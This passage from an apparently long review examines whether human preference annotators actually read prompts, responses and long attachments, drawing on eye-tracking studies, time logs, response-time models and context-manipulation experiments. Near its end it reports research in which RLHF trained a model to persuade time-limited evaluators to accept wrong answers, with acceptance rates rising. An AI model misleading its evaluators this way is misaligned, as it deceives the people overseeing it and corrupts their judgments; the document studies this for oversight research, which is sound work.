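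It is less clear what the predictions show about careful reading. Workers may read more of a response because they already like it, or reading more of it may make them like it. They may also return to their favorite after deciding. A model can use all of these patterns to predict the choice, but its success does not show whether the choice was well founded.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, whose responses an AI judge scored from 1 to 10. Training on preferences predicted from text raised the average score by 0.12 points, training on preferences predicted with mouse data raised it by 0.35, and training on the workers' actual choices raised it by 0.11. Perhaps the predictions filtered out some careless choices. But the comparison somewhat favored the predictions, because they came with confidence levels that the training method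 could use, and the workers' choices did not. When the researchers added gaze data to the mouse data, the improvement shrank to 0.19, even though the predictions became more accurate. They suspect that the prediction model had fitted noise in the webcam recordings.

### Why more time does not mean better reading

The laboratory studies measure reading more precisely, but on very short texts. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had each participant judge 30 pairs of responses. Participants saw each prompt before the responses and could skip up to 15 prompts if they felt they knew too little about the subject, which few annotation projects allow. All participants had at least a master's degree.

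Participants spent more time per word on the worse responses and fixated each word more often. This is compatible with the finding that annotators read less of the responses they reject, because an annotator can look at an odd phrase for a long time and then skip the rest. In the PreferRead example about beef patties, the annotator lingered on the claim about mayonnaise as a weapon. The preferred responses were also longer. "Preferred" here refers to the labels in the original dataset, which did not always match the participants' own choices.

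He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, tracked the eyes of 38 students for their GREAT dataset. The students were taught in English but were not native speakers. For each of 15 pairs of texts, they read one text after the other and then rated which was better. The texts averaged 65 words and were kept to one screen to avoid scrolling. Students spent an average of 21 seconds on each text, reading about 180 words per minute.

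Here, too, the link between time and quality depended on the measure. Students' total fixation time was shorter on texts that other people had rated highly in an earlier study, but their viewing time per pixel was longer. He and colleagues had predicted shorter viewing time per pixel for better texts, and they wrongly present the opposite result as support. Students also looked back more often in the better texts.

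Adding eye movements also improved predictions of the students' own choices. When students had a strong preference, a text-only model identified the preferred response 60% of the time, and the best model with eye movements did so 64% of the time. The improvement was modest even though the study used proper recording equipment and texts short enough to read in full.

These results make it risky to treat a long look as a sign of diligence, because the reader may be interested, confused by bad writing, or unable to decide. A developer who rewarded annotators for time on the page would be rewarding a mix of interest, confusion and indecision.

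### Longer documents

Search engine researchers have studied a related task called relevance judgment, in which people read a document and decide whether it is useful for a search query. *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement* (2018) combined eye tracking with passages that participants marked as relevant. It describes a two-stage process in which people first form a preliminary view of whether the document is relevant, then read on with that view in mind. If annotators read a lease the same way, an early impression that it contains nothing about pets could affect how they read the remaining pages.

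In the same study, document features unrelated to the query were better than query-related features at predicting which parts of a document people would look at. This is worrying for context-grounded judgment, because an annotator checking a lease should look for whatever bears on the user's question. But a passage can answer a query without sharing any words with it. Someone asking about dogs may go straight to the heading "Domestic animals", and a model based mainly on matching words would miss the connection. Relevance judgment is also easier than preference annotation in one respect, because it ends once people have decided whether the document is useful. A preference annotator still has to use the document to compare two responses.

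None of the four recordings of preference judgments comes close to testing this with a long attachment.

| Recording | People | Method | Length of the texts | Analysis of how people read the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Langis and colleagues | 300 online | Blurred text and mouse | Prompt 84 words, responses 142 and 130, on average | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues | 59 online | Webcam and ordinary mouse | Varied, with scrolling for long responses | No, users wrote their own questions |
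| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | 24 in a laboratory | Eye tracker | Responses averaging 58 words | No |
| He and colleagues | 38 in a laboratory | Eye tracker | Texts averaging 65 words | No |

Even in PreferRead, the longest prompt had 231 words, and the longest item had 825 words including both responses. The dataset leaves out the longest tenth of the source material, where the stopping rule predicts the most skipping.

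The recordings probably also make annotators look more careful than they usually are. Participants knew that researchers were recording them, and the blurred page or the green box around their face kept reminding them. The researchers then removed much of the worst data. De Langis and colleagues dropped the 1.9% of trials in which annotators had covered less than a tenth of the words, some of which may have been accidental clicks. He and colleagues dropped 83 of 570 text pairs because of unusual reading times, missing gaze data or late ratings. This cleaning is reasonable for studying how people read, but it removes some of the cases that matter most for estimating how often annotators don't read the text.

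The blurred-text method would be hard to extend to long contexts. Resting the mouse on each word for the minimum 160 milliseconds would take 75 minutes for a 28,000-word document, which is about the average length of Meta's long-context examples. Blurring would also hinder annotators who skim headings or search for a keyword.

An ordinary document viewer might be more useful. It could log which pages annotators open, what they search for, and how long the relevant passage stays on the screen. The finding that the mouse follows the eyes more closely when people have to scroll suggests that these logs could be fairly informative even without a camera. For the lease, they could show whether an annotator reached page 19, but not whether the annotator understood the clause or used it.

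## Time logs and time limits

Many annotation platforms record how long each annotator spends on an item. These times can sometimes show that an annotator didn't read everything. For example, an annotator who labels 1,000 words of responses in 20 seconds would have had to read 3,000 words per minute to finish them. A long time is weaker evidence that the annotator did read everything, because they may have been doing something else.

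### Correcting the clock

Recorded times can be badly wrong. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) paid crowd workers to rate stories of up to 150 words for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to a prompt. Like preference annotators, these workers had to read a prompt and a text before judging, though most rated one story at a time instead of comparing several. Mechanical Turk recorded a mean of 360 seconds per story for one worker, whose actual mean was 22 seconds and median was 13.

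The error arises because workers can accept several tasks at once, and a separate clock runs for each. Suppose a worker opens ten stories in ten tabs and spends 20 seconds on each. The platform records 20 seconds for the first story, 40 for the second and 200 for the tenth, an average of 110. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between a worker's consecutive submissions, which gives the correct 20 seconds.

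This correction can make some workers look faster than they were. Someone might spend a minute on each of five stories and then submit all five within a few seconds. Most of the gaps between submissions would be tiny, and so would the median. The mean would still include the long wait before the batch, so it is a rough upper limit on the time spent per story. The worker with the 13-second median had a mean of only 22 seconds.

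Karpinska and colleagues then removed every rating from workers whose median time was below 40 seconds, which they call a low bar. The stories averaged about 135 tokens, which takes roughly half a minute to read at 238 words per minute, so 40 seconds leaves very little time for the prompt and four ratings. The cut-off removed about 42% of ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. Admitting only workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more barely helped, as the cut-off still removed 35% of ratings. Approval rates are a weak filter because the people who post tasks rarely reject work.

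Average rating time can be a misleading measure of diligence. Three English teachers averaged 69.8 seconds on stories written by people, while one group of crowd workers averaged 135.3 seconds on the same stories. Pauses between submissions probably account for much of the crowd's average, and in every experiment at least a fifth of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds.

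On stories written by GPT-2, an early language model, the teachers slowed down to 87.3 seconds, while a different group of crowd workers averaged 91.5. The teachers said they had spent time trying to work out what the author meant in the strange passages. They also noticed that the stories strayed from their prompts, and rated them 2.54 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.82 for the human stories. Crowd workers who saw only GPT-2 stories rated them 3.44, about the same as other workers rated the human ones.

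Haste does not fully explain the crowd workers' failure. When they rated human and GPT-2 stories side by side, they gave the GPT-2 stories 2.70 for relevance and the human ones 3.49. Preference annotators always have a second response to compare, which may help them notice that one has ignored the prompt. The comparison would help less if both responses ignored the prompt.

### Newer logs

These workers were rating the output of a very old model, on a platform with well-known quality problems. Recent logs show longer times, though mostly from small or selected groups. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), participants took 79 seconds per comparison when they read the responses and 136 seconds when they listened to them. They found the two versions about equally difficult and failed attention checks at similar rates. The researchers attribute the extra time to the fixed pace of audio.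 Speech is usually slower than reading, so the gap is not evidence that the readers skimmed.

The most detailed recent time log comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven students of English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, each compared 60 pairs of short stories. They picked the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and then overall. The students' median times ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes per pair, and the median across all 420 judgments was 5.2 minutes.

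The average pair had about 1,070 words, which takes 4.5 minutes to read at 238 words per minute. An annotator working at the overall median pace could read everything once and have a little under a minute left for six choices. The slowest annotator had time to read everything at a leisurely pace or reread parts of it. To read everything, the fastest would have needed to read almost 600 words per minute, twice the upper end of the usual range, and would have had no time left to choose.

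The researchers kept the fastest annotator's judgments, explaining that this person was an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace throughout. Removing this annotator also changed the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, less than removing some slower annotators did.

This second argument is weak, because removing someone who guessed would also have changed little. Annotators preferred the stories from "reasoning" models, which are trained to deliberate before answering, in 55.2% of their overall judgments. If one of the seven annotators had flipped a coin every time, removing that person would have raised the figure to only about 56.1%. Someone who skimmed consistently would probably also have kept a steady pace.

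Agreement can't settle the question either, since any two annotators chose the same story only 53.8% of the time. According to an earlier version of the study, the quality checks reduce the concern about failed annotation but don't eliminate it. Under similar time pressure, skimming helped Duggan and Payne's students with main ideas but not reliably with minor details. A skimmer might therefore judge a story's emotional effect reasonably well but miss a clause in a lease.

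### Time spent on long documents

If annotators read their material in full, they should take longer when it is longer. *FinanceComplexQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long six people each took to review 50 question-answer pairs based on financial documents. This was not preference annotation, but the reviewers also had to check answers against a long text. The table shows each person's average time per pair.

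| Reviewer | Language | Average document length | Minutes per pair | Score for correctness and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese | 7,343 | 3.2 | 76 |
| 2 | Chinese | 12,909 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 3 | Chinese | 15,519 | 2.0 | 75 |
| 6 | English | 16,992 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 4 | English | 27,191 | 11.3 | 92 |
| 5 | English | 29,784 | 4.1 | 78 |

Chinese reviewers with longer documents took less time, and the English reviewer with the longest documents was by far the fastest. Each person worked on different kinds of documents, so it is unclear from the table whether longer times reflect slower reviewers or more difficult material, and six people are too few to show a trend. Cheng and colleagues conclude that length alone does not determine difficulty.

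The times show that the reviewers can't have read the English documents in full. Reviewer 4 spent about nine and a half hours on 50 pairs. The benchmark has roughly two questions per document of this type, so those pairs would involve about 25 documents. Cheng and colleagues give document lengths loosely as tokens or words. Even if they mean tokens, which would make the documents shorter, reading all 25 once would take around 36 hours. Reviewer 4 must have looked for the relevant passages, and still got the highest score.

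Spending a long time did not guarantee a good score. Reviewer 6 took ten minutes per pair and scored zero, while reviewer 3 took two minutes and scored 75. A score of zero over 50 pairs suggests a problem with the instructions or the reference answers more than a failure to read. Cheng and colleagues say the reference answers may need more careful calibration.

The time annotators take depends more closely on the amount of material when they can't search it. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), five people ranked pairs of traffic simulations, which a viewer can't search for the one car that behaves oddly. They needed 0.7 seconds on average when the scene contained one road user, 9.8 seconds with 20 and 42.1 seconds with 80.

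### What a short time can mean

A time log doesn't show whether an annotator finished quickly because they were careless, were an expert, had an easy item, or strongly preferred one of the responses.

Other evidence can sometimes show whether an annotator who finished quickly was careless. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, rejected nearly 30% of their crowd workers' submissions because the workers had finished in under 25 seconds. These submissions typically gave the same score in every category, usually ten out of ten, so the workers were probably careless. A single choice between two responses can't show such a pattern, so a developer would have to look across many items, for instance for an annotator who nearly always picks the response on the left.

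A cut-off therefore removes some good labels, and the share it removes is not the share of careless ones. Suppose that annotators skip most of the text for 30% of labels, and that 80% of those labels take less than 40 seconds. Suppose also that a quarter of the careful labels take less than 40 seconds, because the annotator is an expert or the item is easy. A 40-second cut-off would then remove

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 41.5%

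of all labels, almost the same as the average in Karpinska and colleagues' experiments. Yet about two-fifths of the removed labels would be careful ones. The cut-off would still be useful here, since it would reduce the careless share of the remaining labels from 30% to about 10%. It would also leave a dataset with fewer easy items and fewer experts, and this could matter if the developer wants the labels to represent ordinary use.

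Time cut-offs also don't catch annotators who read the wrong thing. One annotator might spend two minutes reading both responses to the lease question without ever opening the lease, while another spends the same two minutes skimming the responses and finding the clause on page 19 with a quick search. Their total times would be identical, but a log of the pages they opened could show the difference.

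### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Some researchers see quick choices as useful information. A preference label shows which response someone chose but not how strongly they preferred it, and psychologists have found that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of a user who quickly skips a product because they strongly want to skip it. If the same held for preference annotation, developers could use response times to learn how strong preferences are without asking extra questions.

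The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. It describes a decision as a running total of evidence that drifts toward the better option while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses when the total reaches an upper or lower boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies this to two responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B). If d is the difference between the scores, the evidence at time t is

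S(t) = d·t + B(t)

where B(t) is random noise (a standard Brownian motion), and the person chooses when S(t) reaches +½ or −½. With these boundaries, the chance of choosing the higher-scoring response is σ(d), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. The average time to decide is

E[t] = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

which is longest when the responses are tied and falls as the gap grows.

| Score gap d | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time, relative to a tie |
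|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |

When the score gap grows from two points to four, the choices hardly change, because people pick the better response almost every time in both cases, but the average decision time falls by more than a third. Decision times are therefore most informative about strong preferences, where choices alone provide little information. In this model, a developer could recover the score gap d directly by coding the choices as +½ and −½ and dividing the average choice by the average time.

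*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses this result to adapt a reward model to people whose preferences were not in its training data. The paper proves that choices alone are not enough for this in general, and that adding response times solves the problem. The proof assumes groups of annotators who share underlying preferences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a training method in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned rewards.

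In the drift-diffusion model above, however, response time includes only the time spent deciding. An annotator comparing two long responses may spend several minutes reading and only a few seconds deciding, so ordinary differences in reading time can obscure differences in decision time.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to deal with this by comparing like with like. They used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each, which records the time spent on every annotation. They grouped annotations by annotator and by text length, and within each group formed small rankings in which the faster choice counted as the stronger preference. Let s₁ be the reward model's score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the faster comparison, and s₂ the gap in the slower one. Training then maximizes

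e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

This rewards the model for scoring the chosen response above the rejected one in both comparisons, and for making the gap larger in the faster comparison. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability. The method assumes only that faster choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences, not that a given number of seconds corresponds to a given strength.

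It worked well on simulated data, where the researchers had generated the response times to follow preference strength, but it failed on the real response times from MultiPref. The table shows how the resulting reward models scored on RewardBench 2, a separate test.

| Signal used for preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry training) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
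| Random rankings | 47.7 |
| Annotators' own statement of a slight or clear preference | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

The rankings based on time did no better than random ones. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the responses on several qualities and justify their choice, so the recorded times include a lot of form-filling. Times might be more useful in a dataset where annotators only had to choose a response. The rankings based on agreement between annotators did succeed, which shows that the method can work with a good signal, though collecting four labels per item costs much more than recording a time.

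Partial reading is also a problem for this approach, because annotators who feel sure tend to stop early even when their confidence is misplaced. Suppose an annotator prefers the well-organized "yes" about the dog after 30 seconds without opening the lease, but spends four minutes on another item of similar length and checks the attachment. A method that treats speed as strength of preference would give the first label more weight. Grouping by annotator and text length would not prevent this, because the same person labeled both items and the items are similar in length.

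Developers who want to use response times would first need to separate reading time from deciding time. They could start the clock once the annotator has opened the attachment and scrolled through both responses. But the skipped endings of rejected responses in PreferRead suggest that people probably begin to form a preference while they read, so the two have no clear boundary.

### Time limits in commercial rating

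Researchers usually let annotators take as long as they like, but commercial raters may have to work against a timer. In July 2023, Davey Alba reported that contractors checking answers from Google's chatbot Bard faced deadlines as short as three minutes, according to documents seen by Bloomberg. One rater, Ed Stackhouse, had written to the US Congress that May, warning that the pace of the work could make Bard a "dangerous" product.

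In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian on raters who worked on Google's models through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater initially had 30 minutes per task. The limit later fell to 15 minutes, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, sometimes longer. She began to doubt the quality of her work.

At 238 words per minute, an annotator can read two responses of this length in just over four minutes, which leaves almost eleven of the fifteen minutes for the prompt, the fact-checking and the rating. The limit is more likely to cut short the fact-checking than the reading, since tracing a single dubious claim can take several minutes. With a three-minute limit, reading one 500-word answer would leave less than a minute for everything else.

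Neither limit gives annotators enough time to read a long attachment. An annotator who did nothing but read for 15 minutes could get through about 3,600 words, or roughly an eighth of a 28,000-word document. They would have to search for the relevant passage or judge the responses without it.

These reports describe particular projects and rely partly on workers unhappy enough to talk to a journalist, so they don't show how much time most commercial raters get. Raters paid per task may also finish well before the limit. Still, timers make a time log harder to interpret. When the limit is tight, careful and careless annotators both finish within it, and the long times that would otherwise identify difficult items disappear.

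### Contexts that developers don't ask people to label

Developers can avoid the problem of long contexts by not asking people to label them. When training Llama 3, Meta relied mostly on synthetic long-context examples in the earlier stage, then used only short contexts in the later stage, when the model learned from preference labels. Meta found that this did not harm the model's performance on long-context tasks, as long as the model was already good at them, and suspected that the preference stage had too few training steps to do much damage.

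This is a reasonable engineering choice, but a model can keep its ability to find facts in a long document without learning which of two responses people would prefer after reading it. If no preference annotator judges responses to long documents, the labels can't correct a model's tendency to give polished answers that overlook part of the document.

Whether human labels are practical depends on how much annotators need to read. Suppose a developer wanted 40,000 comparisons, about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, each with a different 28,000-word document. Reading every document once, to get one label per comparison, would take about 78,000 hours, or 39 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. If annotators could find what they needed in 11 minutes, as Cheng and colleagues' slowest reviewer did on average, the same labels would take less than four years of work, which a large developer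 could afford. Human labels therefore look feasible for questions about a specific clause or figure, but labeling summaries would take closer to 39 years of work.

The researchers who timed people watching traffic simulations estimated that one annotator would need 633 days to rank all the pairs in their data, and constructed the rankings from existing recordings of human driving instead.

Another option is to give annotators a shorter substitute for the context. Gillick and Liu estimated that a judge would need about 25 minutes to read or skim ten news articles, and five more to assess a 100-word summary of them. To save time, they showed crowd workers two summaries written by experts instead of the articles. The workers gave the highest score for overall quality to a simple program that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Expert judges in an official evaluation had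 ranked it sixth out of eight, although they gave it the top score for linguistic quality.

The workers seem to have favored the most fluent summary, even though they had expert summaries that set out the important facts. A short and relevant context was therefore not enough to make them put content ahead of fluency. The workers differed from the experts in training as well as in what they had to read, so the comparison can't show how much of the error came from removing the articles.

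## Experiments that change the context or the time to read it

A cleaner experiment than Gillick and Liu's keeps the annotators and responses the same and changes only the context or the time to read it. If labels depend on the context, removing it, corrupting it or cutting the reading time should change the labels.

People also disagree when nothing has changed, so a researcher needs a baseline:

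effect of the context = share of label pairs that differ when the context changes − share that differ when it stays the same

If a researcher rewrites page 19 of the lease to permit dogs, the right answer reverses. Two careful readers who are each right 85% of the time would then give different labels 74.5% of the time if they saw different versions, and 25.5% of the time if they saw the same one. This increase in disagreement is 49 percentage points for careful readers and zero for annotators who never open the lease, however often those annotators agree with each other.

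An effect of zero is harder to interpret, because annotators may have failed to look at the clause, understand it, use it or record what they noticed.

### Hiding the earlier conversation

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) hid parts of 40 conversations in which one person recommends movies to another. Crowd workers saw none, some or all of the earlier turns before judging one reply from each conversation. Three workers judged each reply in each condition. The conversations were short, at about 150 words each.

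In one task, workers judged whether a recommended movie fit what the user had asked for. They said yes more often when they couldn't see the earlier turns, perhaps because they had no evidence against the recommendation. Labels given with no history matched those given with full history for only 61% of replies. Agreement between workers, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.53 with no history to 0.70 with full history. If every worker had ignored the history, they would have had no reason to agree more when it was shown, so at least some of them read and used it.

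Annotators who skip the history may be too generous in the same way. In preference annotation this would do little harm if they were equally generous to both responses, because only the difference between the responses matters. Skipping the history would do more harm when it reveals a problem with only one response, such as recommending a movie the user has already rejected.

Workers also rated how useful each reply was on a three-point scale, and for this task they also saw the user's next message. Labels with no history and with full history matched only 15% of the time. Random ratings would match about a third of the time, so the history must have shifted the ratings systematically. Workers agreed with each other less when they saw the full history (kappa 0.56) than when they saw part of it (0.68). Siro and colleagues explain that the full history sometimes conflicted with the user's next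 message, as when the user agreed to watch a movie that had already come up. Reading more may increase disagreement in such cases.

Workers agreed well on relevance (kappa 0.75) when they saw only the current exchange and the user's first request, which a program found by searching for phrases such as "looking for". When they instead saw GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted, kappa was 0.51, no better than with no history. The first request probably worked because users in this dataset rarely change their minds. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users to check the labels against, and they caution that workers who agreed may not have chosen the most accurate label.

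### Adding context to preference judgments

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test on actual preference choices. The researchers started with prompts that omit important context. For example, whether coffee is good for someone depends partly on whether they have high blood pressure. Language models wrote the missing context as a list of up to ten questions with answers. The researchers collected 2,700 ratings from people who compared two responses with or without this list.

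The most informative comparison used the same responses and changed only the evaluators' access to the context. The table shows how often each model won the majority vote.

| Models compared | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini-1.5-Flash | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet / Llama-3.1-405B | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% |
| Gemma-2-27B / Jamba-1.5-Large | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% |

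The remaining votes were ties. Only the Claude result changed much, mostly toward ties, and with 80 to 85 prompts per figure even that could be chance. GPT-4o overtook Gemini among human evaluators, 53% to 33%, only when the models had also seen the context before responding. That reversal shows that GPT-4o adapted better to the context, not that evaluators judged the same responses differently.

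The totals can stay the same even if many individual labels flip, for example when the context favors one model on half the prompts and the other model on the rest.

In this comparison, agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, from 66–71% to 71–75%. None of the three increases was statistically significant for human evaluators. The percentages are also inflated, because Malaviya and colleagues counted how many of three evaluators matched the majority. Three people flipping coins between two responses would average 75% on this measure, or about 69% if each also chose "tie" a tenth of the time.

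With context, the share of evaluators' written reasons that concerned surface features such as style also fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. But these evaluators first had to mark whether each response satisfied every point in the list. The experiment therefore tested the context together with a checklist that made it hard to ignore. Annotators who find the same facts in an optional attachment may use them less.

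### Mixing translations from different systems

Annotators can tell that something is missing when context is removed, but corrupting the context can reveal whether they notice a problem by themselves. Researchers who evaluate translations now often show annotators the whole document instead of single segments (sentences or paragraphs), to let them judge whether the parts fit together. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing the whole document has this effect by corrupting context in translations from English into Korean.

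They used 307 segments from news, social media and literature, each translated by nine machine translation systems and one human. Annotators saw every translation in three conditions:

- by itself, as an isolated segment
- in a coherent document translated by one system
- in a mixed document, with segments in the original order but from different systems

Two annotators scored each of the 3,070 translations in each condition, for a total of 18,420 annotations. The ten annotators were professional translators earning $40 an hour, and they didn't know that some documents were mixed. For each segment, they marked errors, labeled each as major or minor, and gave a score from 0 to 100.

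Mixing disrupts Korean text in an obvious way, because the verb at the end of a sentence shows the level of politeness. In one mixed passage, three consecutive sentences used three different levels. Annotators had instructions, with worked examples, to mark such inconsistencies and lower the score, so the mixed documents should have scored worse.

| Condition | Mean score | Errors marked per segment | Seconds per segment |
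|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated segments | 85.56 | 2.36 | 76 |
| Coherent documents | 86.11 | 2.31 | 61 |
| Mixed documents | 86.93 | 2.37 | 56 |

The mixed documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones. Annotators didn't mark more errors near the boundaries between segments, where the inconsistencies should have been easiest to see. Fourteen automatic metrics also failed to distinguish the two kinds of document.

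Kim and colleagues compared the scores that the same annotator had given to the same segment in coherent and mixed documents. They used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can miss a real difference if the study is too small, so it could not establish that the scores were equivalent. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least 3 points in either direction. To reject that assumption, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely between −3 and +3. Segments in coherent documents scored 1.00 point lower on average, with an interval from −2.05 to +0.04, which met the criterion for equivalence.

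A margin of 3 points is generous here, since it exceeds the gap between the first and fourth of the ten systems in coherent documents. But the upper end of the interval is only 0.04, so the data are consistent with at most a very small penalty for incoherence.

The annotators did spend less time per segment when they saw a document, perhaps because they didn't have to work out the setting of each one from scratch. But they were no slower with mixed documents than with coherent ones, though one might expect them to be if the inconsistencies had made them stop and reread.

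Kim and colleagues also examined how well the scores for isolated segments predicted the scores in documents, after averaging each system's scores for each source document. The averages for isolated segments explained 52% of the variation in the averages from mixed documents (R² = 0.52), but only 20% in those from coherent documents (R² = 0.20). Kim and colleagues conclude that annotators let the surrounding text influence their scores when it was coherent, and judged each segment separately when it wasn't.

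This would mean that annotators did use the context in coherent documents. Random noise could also lower R², but it should have reduced agreement about both individual segments and whole documents. Kim and colleagues point out that annotators agreed slightly less about individual segments in coherent documents, but more about the documents as a whole (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.186, compared with 0.149 for documents scored in isolated pieces). These differences are small.

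The way the researchers distributed the work suggests another explanation. Presumably the same two annotators scored all of a coherent document, so one lenient annotator would raise its average. Mixing spreads a system's segments over several documents and probably over more annotators, whose differences in leniency partly cancel out. Averages from mixed documents would then be easier to predict even if the annotators ignored the context.

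The system rankings were also less consistent than the average scores. Five of the 45 pairs of systems changed order between coherent and mixed documents. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the systems having nearly equal scores, but the system IRB-MT scored 2.3 points above GemTrans in coherent documents and 4.2 points below it in mixed ones. Coherence may have affected how annotators scored some systems without affecting the overall average. The reversal could also be another effect of who scored which document.

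### Whether the protocol or the annotator was blind

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could perceive the inconsistencies. Three researchers saw 102 pairs of passages, each with the same six segments in a coherent and a mixed version. When asked which version read like the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent one 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that "what is blind is the protocol, not the annotator", arguing that the annotators' form had no suitable place for a judgment about the whole document.

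A form that scores one segment at a time could cause this. If three sentences use three levels of politeness, each may be correct by itself, and the annotator has to decide which one to penalize. Some annotators may have noticed the shift but not lowered any of the three scores.

But the check doesn't show that the annotators noticed the inconsistencies. Its participants were not the ten translators, and they were looking for inconsistency in two versions of a short passage, while the translators had a single version and many other things to check. The experiment shows only that the inconsistencies were not too subtle to see. The translators may have read each segment carefully without comparing it with its neighbors. They may also have noticed the inconsistencies but left them out of their judgments, perhaps because they considered them minor, or failed to record them.

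The finding also covers only one language pair, one scoring method and one kind of incoherence. Mixing doesn't change the content of the source text, so it can't show whether annotators would catch a translation that contradicts an earlier paragraph.

Unlike people doing this task, preference annotators make one choice about each pair as a whole, so they can prefer the response without an inconsistency and don't have to assign the inconsistency to a particular sentence. In this respect, preference annotation is closer to the check that succeeded 87.3% of the time than to the main experiment. However, people in the check were told which property to look for. If they had been asked "Which translation is better?", the result might have been much closer to 50%.

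The main lesson for preference annotation is that showing people context doesn't ensure that they use it when judging. The HelpSteer3-Preference annotators, for example, saw the whole conversation but evaluated only the final reply, much as the translators saw the whole document but scored single segments. Both groups also had instructions to watch for inconsistencies, but the instructions weren't enough for the translators. A developer could test whether annotators use the context by replacing an earlier turn with one that contradicts one of the two replies and checking whether they switch to the other reply.

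### Forty seconds with a long article

The translators had as much time as they wanted. Researchers can instead keep the context the same and shorten the reading time to see what happens when people can't read everything. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this in *QuALITY* while building a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories. The texts averaged about 5,200 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at 238 words per minute.

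Crowd workers in the timed condition first read a question and its four possible answers. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to answer after the text disappeared. At normal reading speed, they could read about 160 words in 40 seconds, or 4% of the text. Workers in the untimed condition read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Both groups earned a bonus for correct answers.

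Timed workers answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, and untimed workers 91.2%. The untimed figure is slightly inflated because the untimed workers' majority vote helped determine the right answers. But when Pang and colleagues asked three new people to answer each of 367 questions without a time limit, their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time.

Guessing alone would give 25%. If k is the share of questions that a worker knows the answer to, and the worker guesses the rest, then

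share of right answers = k + 0.25(1 − k)

This gives k = 31% for the timed workers and 88% for the untimed ones. Even 31% may be too high, because some wrong options must have been recognizable without the text. The best language model that Pang and colleagues tested on the questions and answer options alone got 43% right.

The timed workers were making an effort, since they got 83.8% right on gold questions that the researchers had designed to be answerable in 45 seconds, such as who said a particular sentence. Their accuracy on the ordinary questions also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the workers developed better ways of searching. Experienced annotators might therefore do better with a long attachment than a first test suggests.

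For most questions, workers didn't need the whole text. Pang and colleagues call a question hard if most timed workers got it wrong, and half the questions were hard. Untimed workers said that only 26% of their answers to hard questions required a third of the text or more, compared with 22% for easy questions. So timed workers often failed on questions that a few paragraphs could have answered, because they either didn't find those paragraphs or didn't have time to understand them.

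Skimming probably lowers accuracy less in ordinary annotation than the gap between 48% and 91% suggests. Pang and colleagues paid the question writers a bonus for questions that untimed readers could answer and timed workers could not. Few users try to ask such questions, although a request for a summary or for a character's motives may also be hard to answer after skimming. Preference annotators also rarely have as little as 40 seconds to read.

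### Persuasive wrong answers under a time limit

Later experiments used the same texts to study people who supervise AI without reading everything. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), participants had five minutes per question, could ask an AI assistant about the text, and were told not to read the story from start to finish.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training rewards a model for convincing people. The model, which was meant to help evaluators, chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the text, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most of the 35 evaluators described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Evaluators earned $3 for a right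 decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The researchers compared the model before and after RLHF, using two reward models. They ran a similar experiment in which ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Long texts, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
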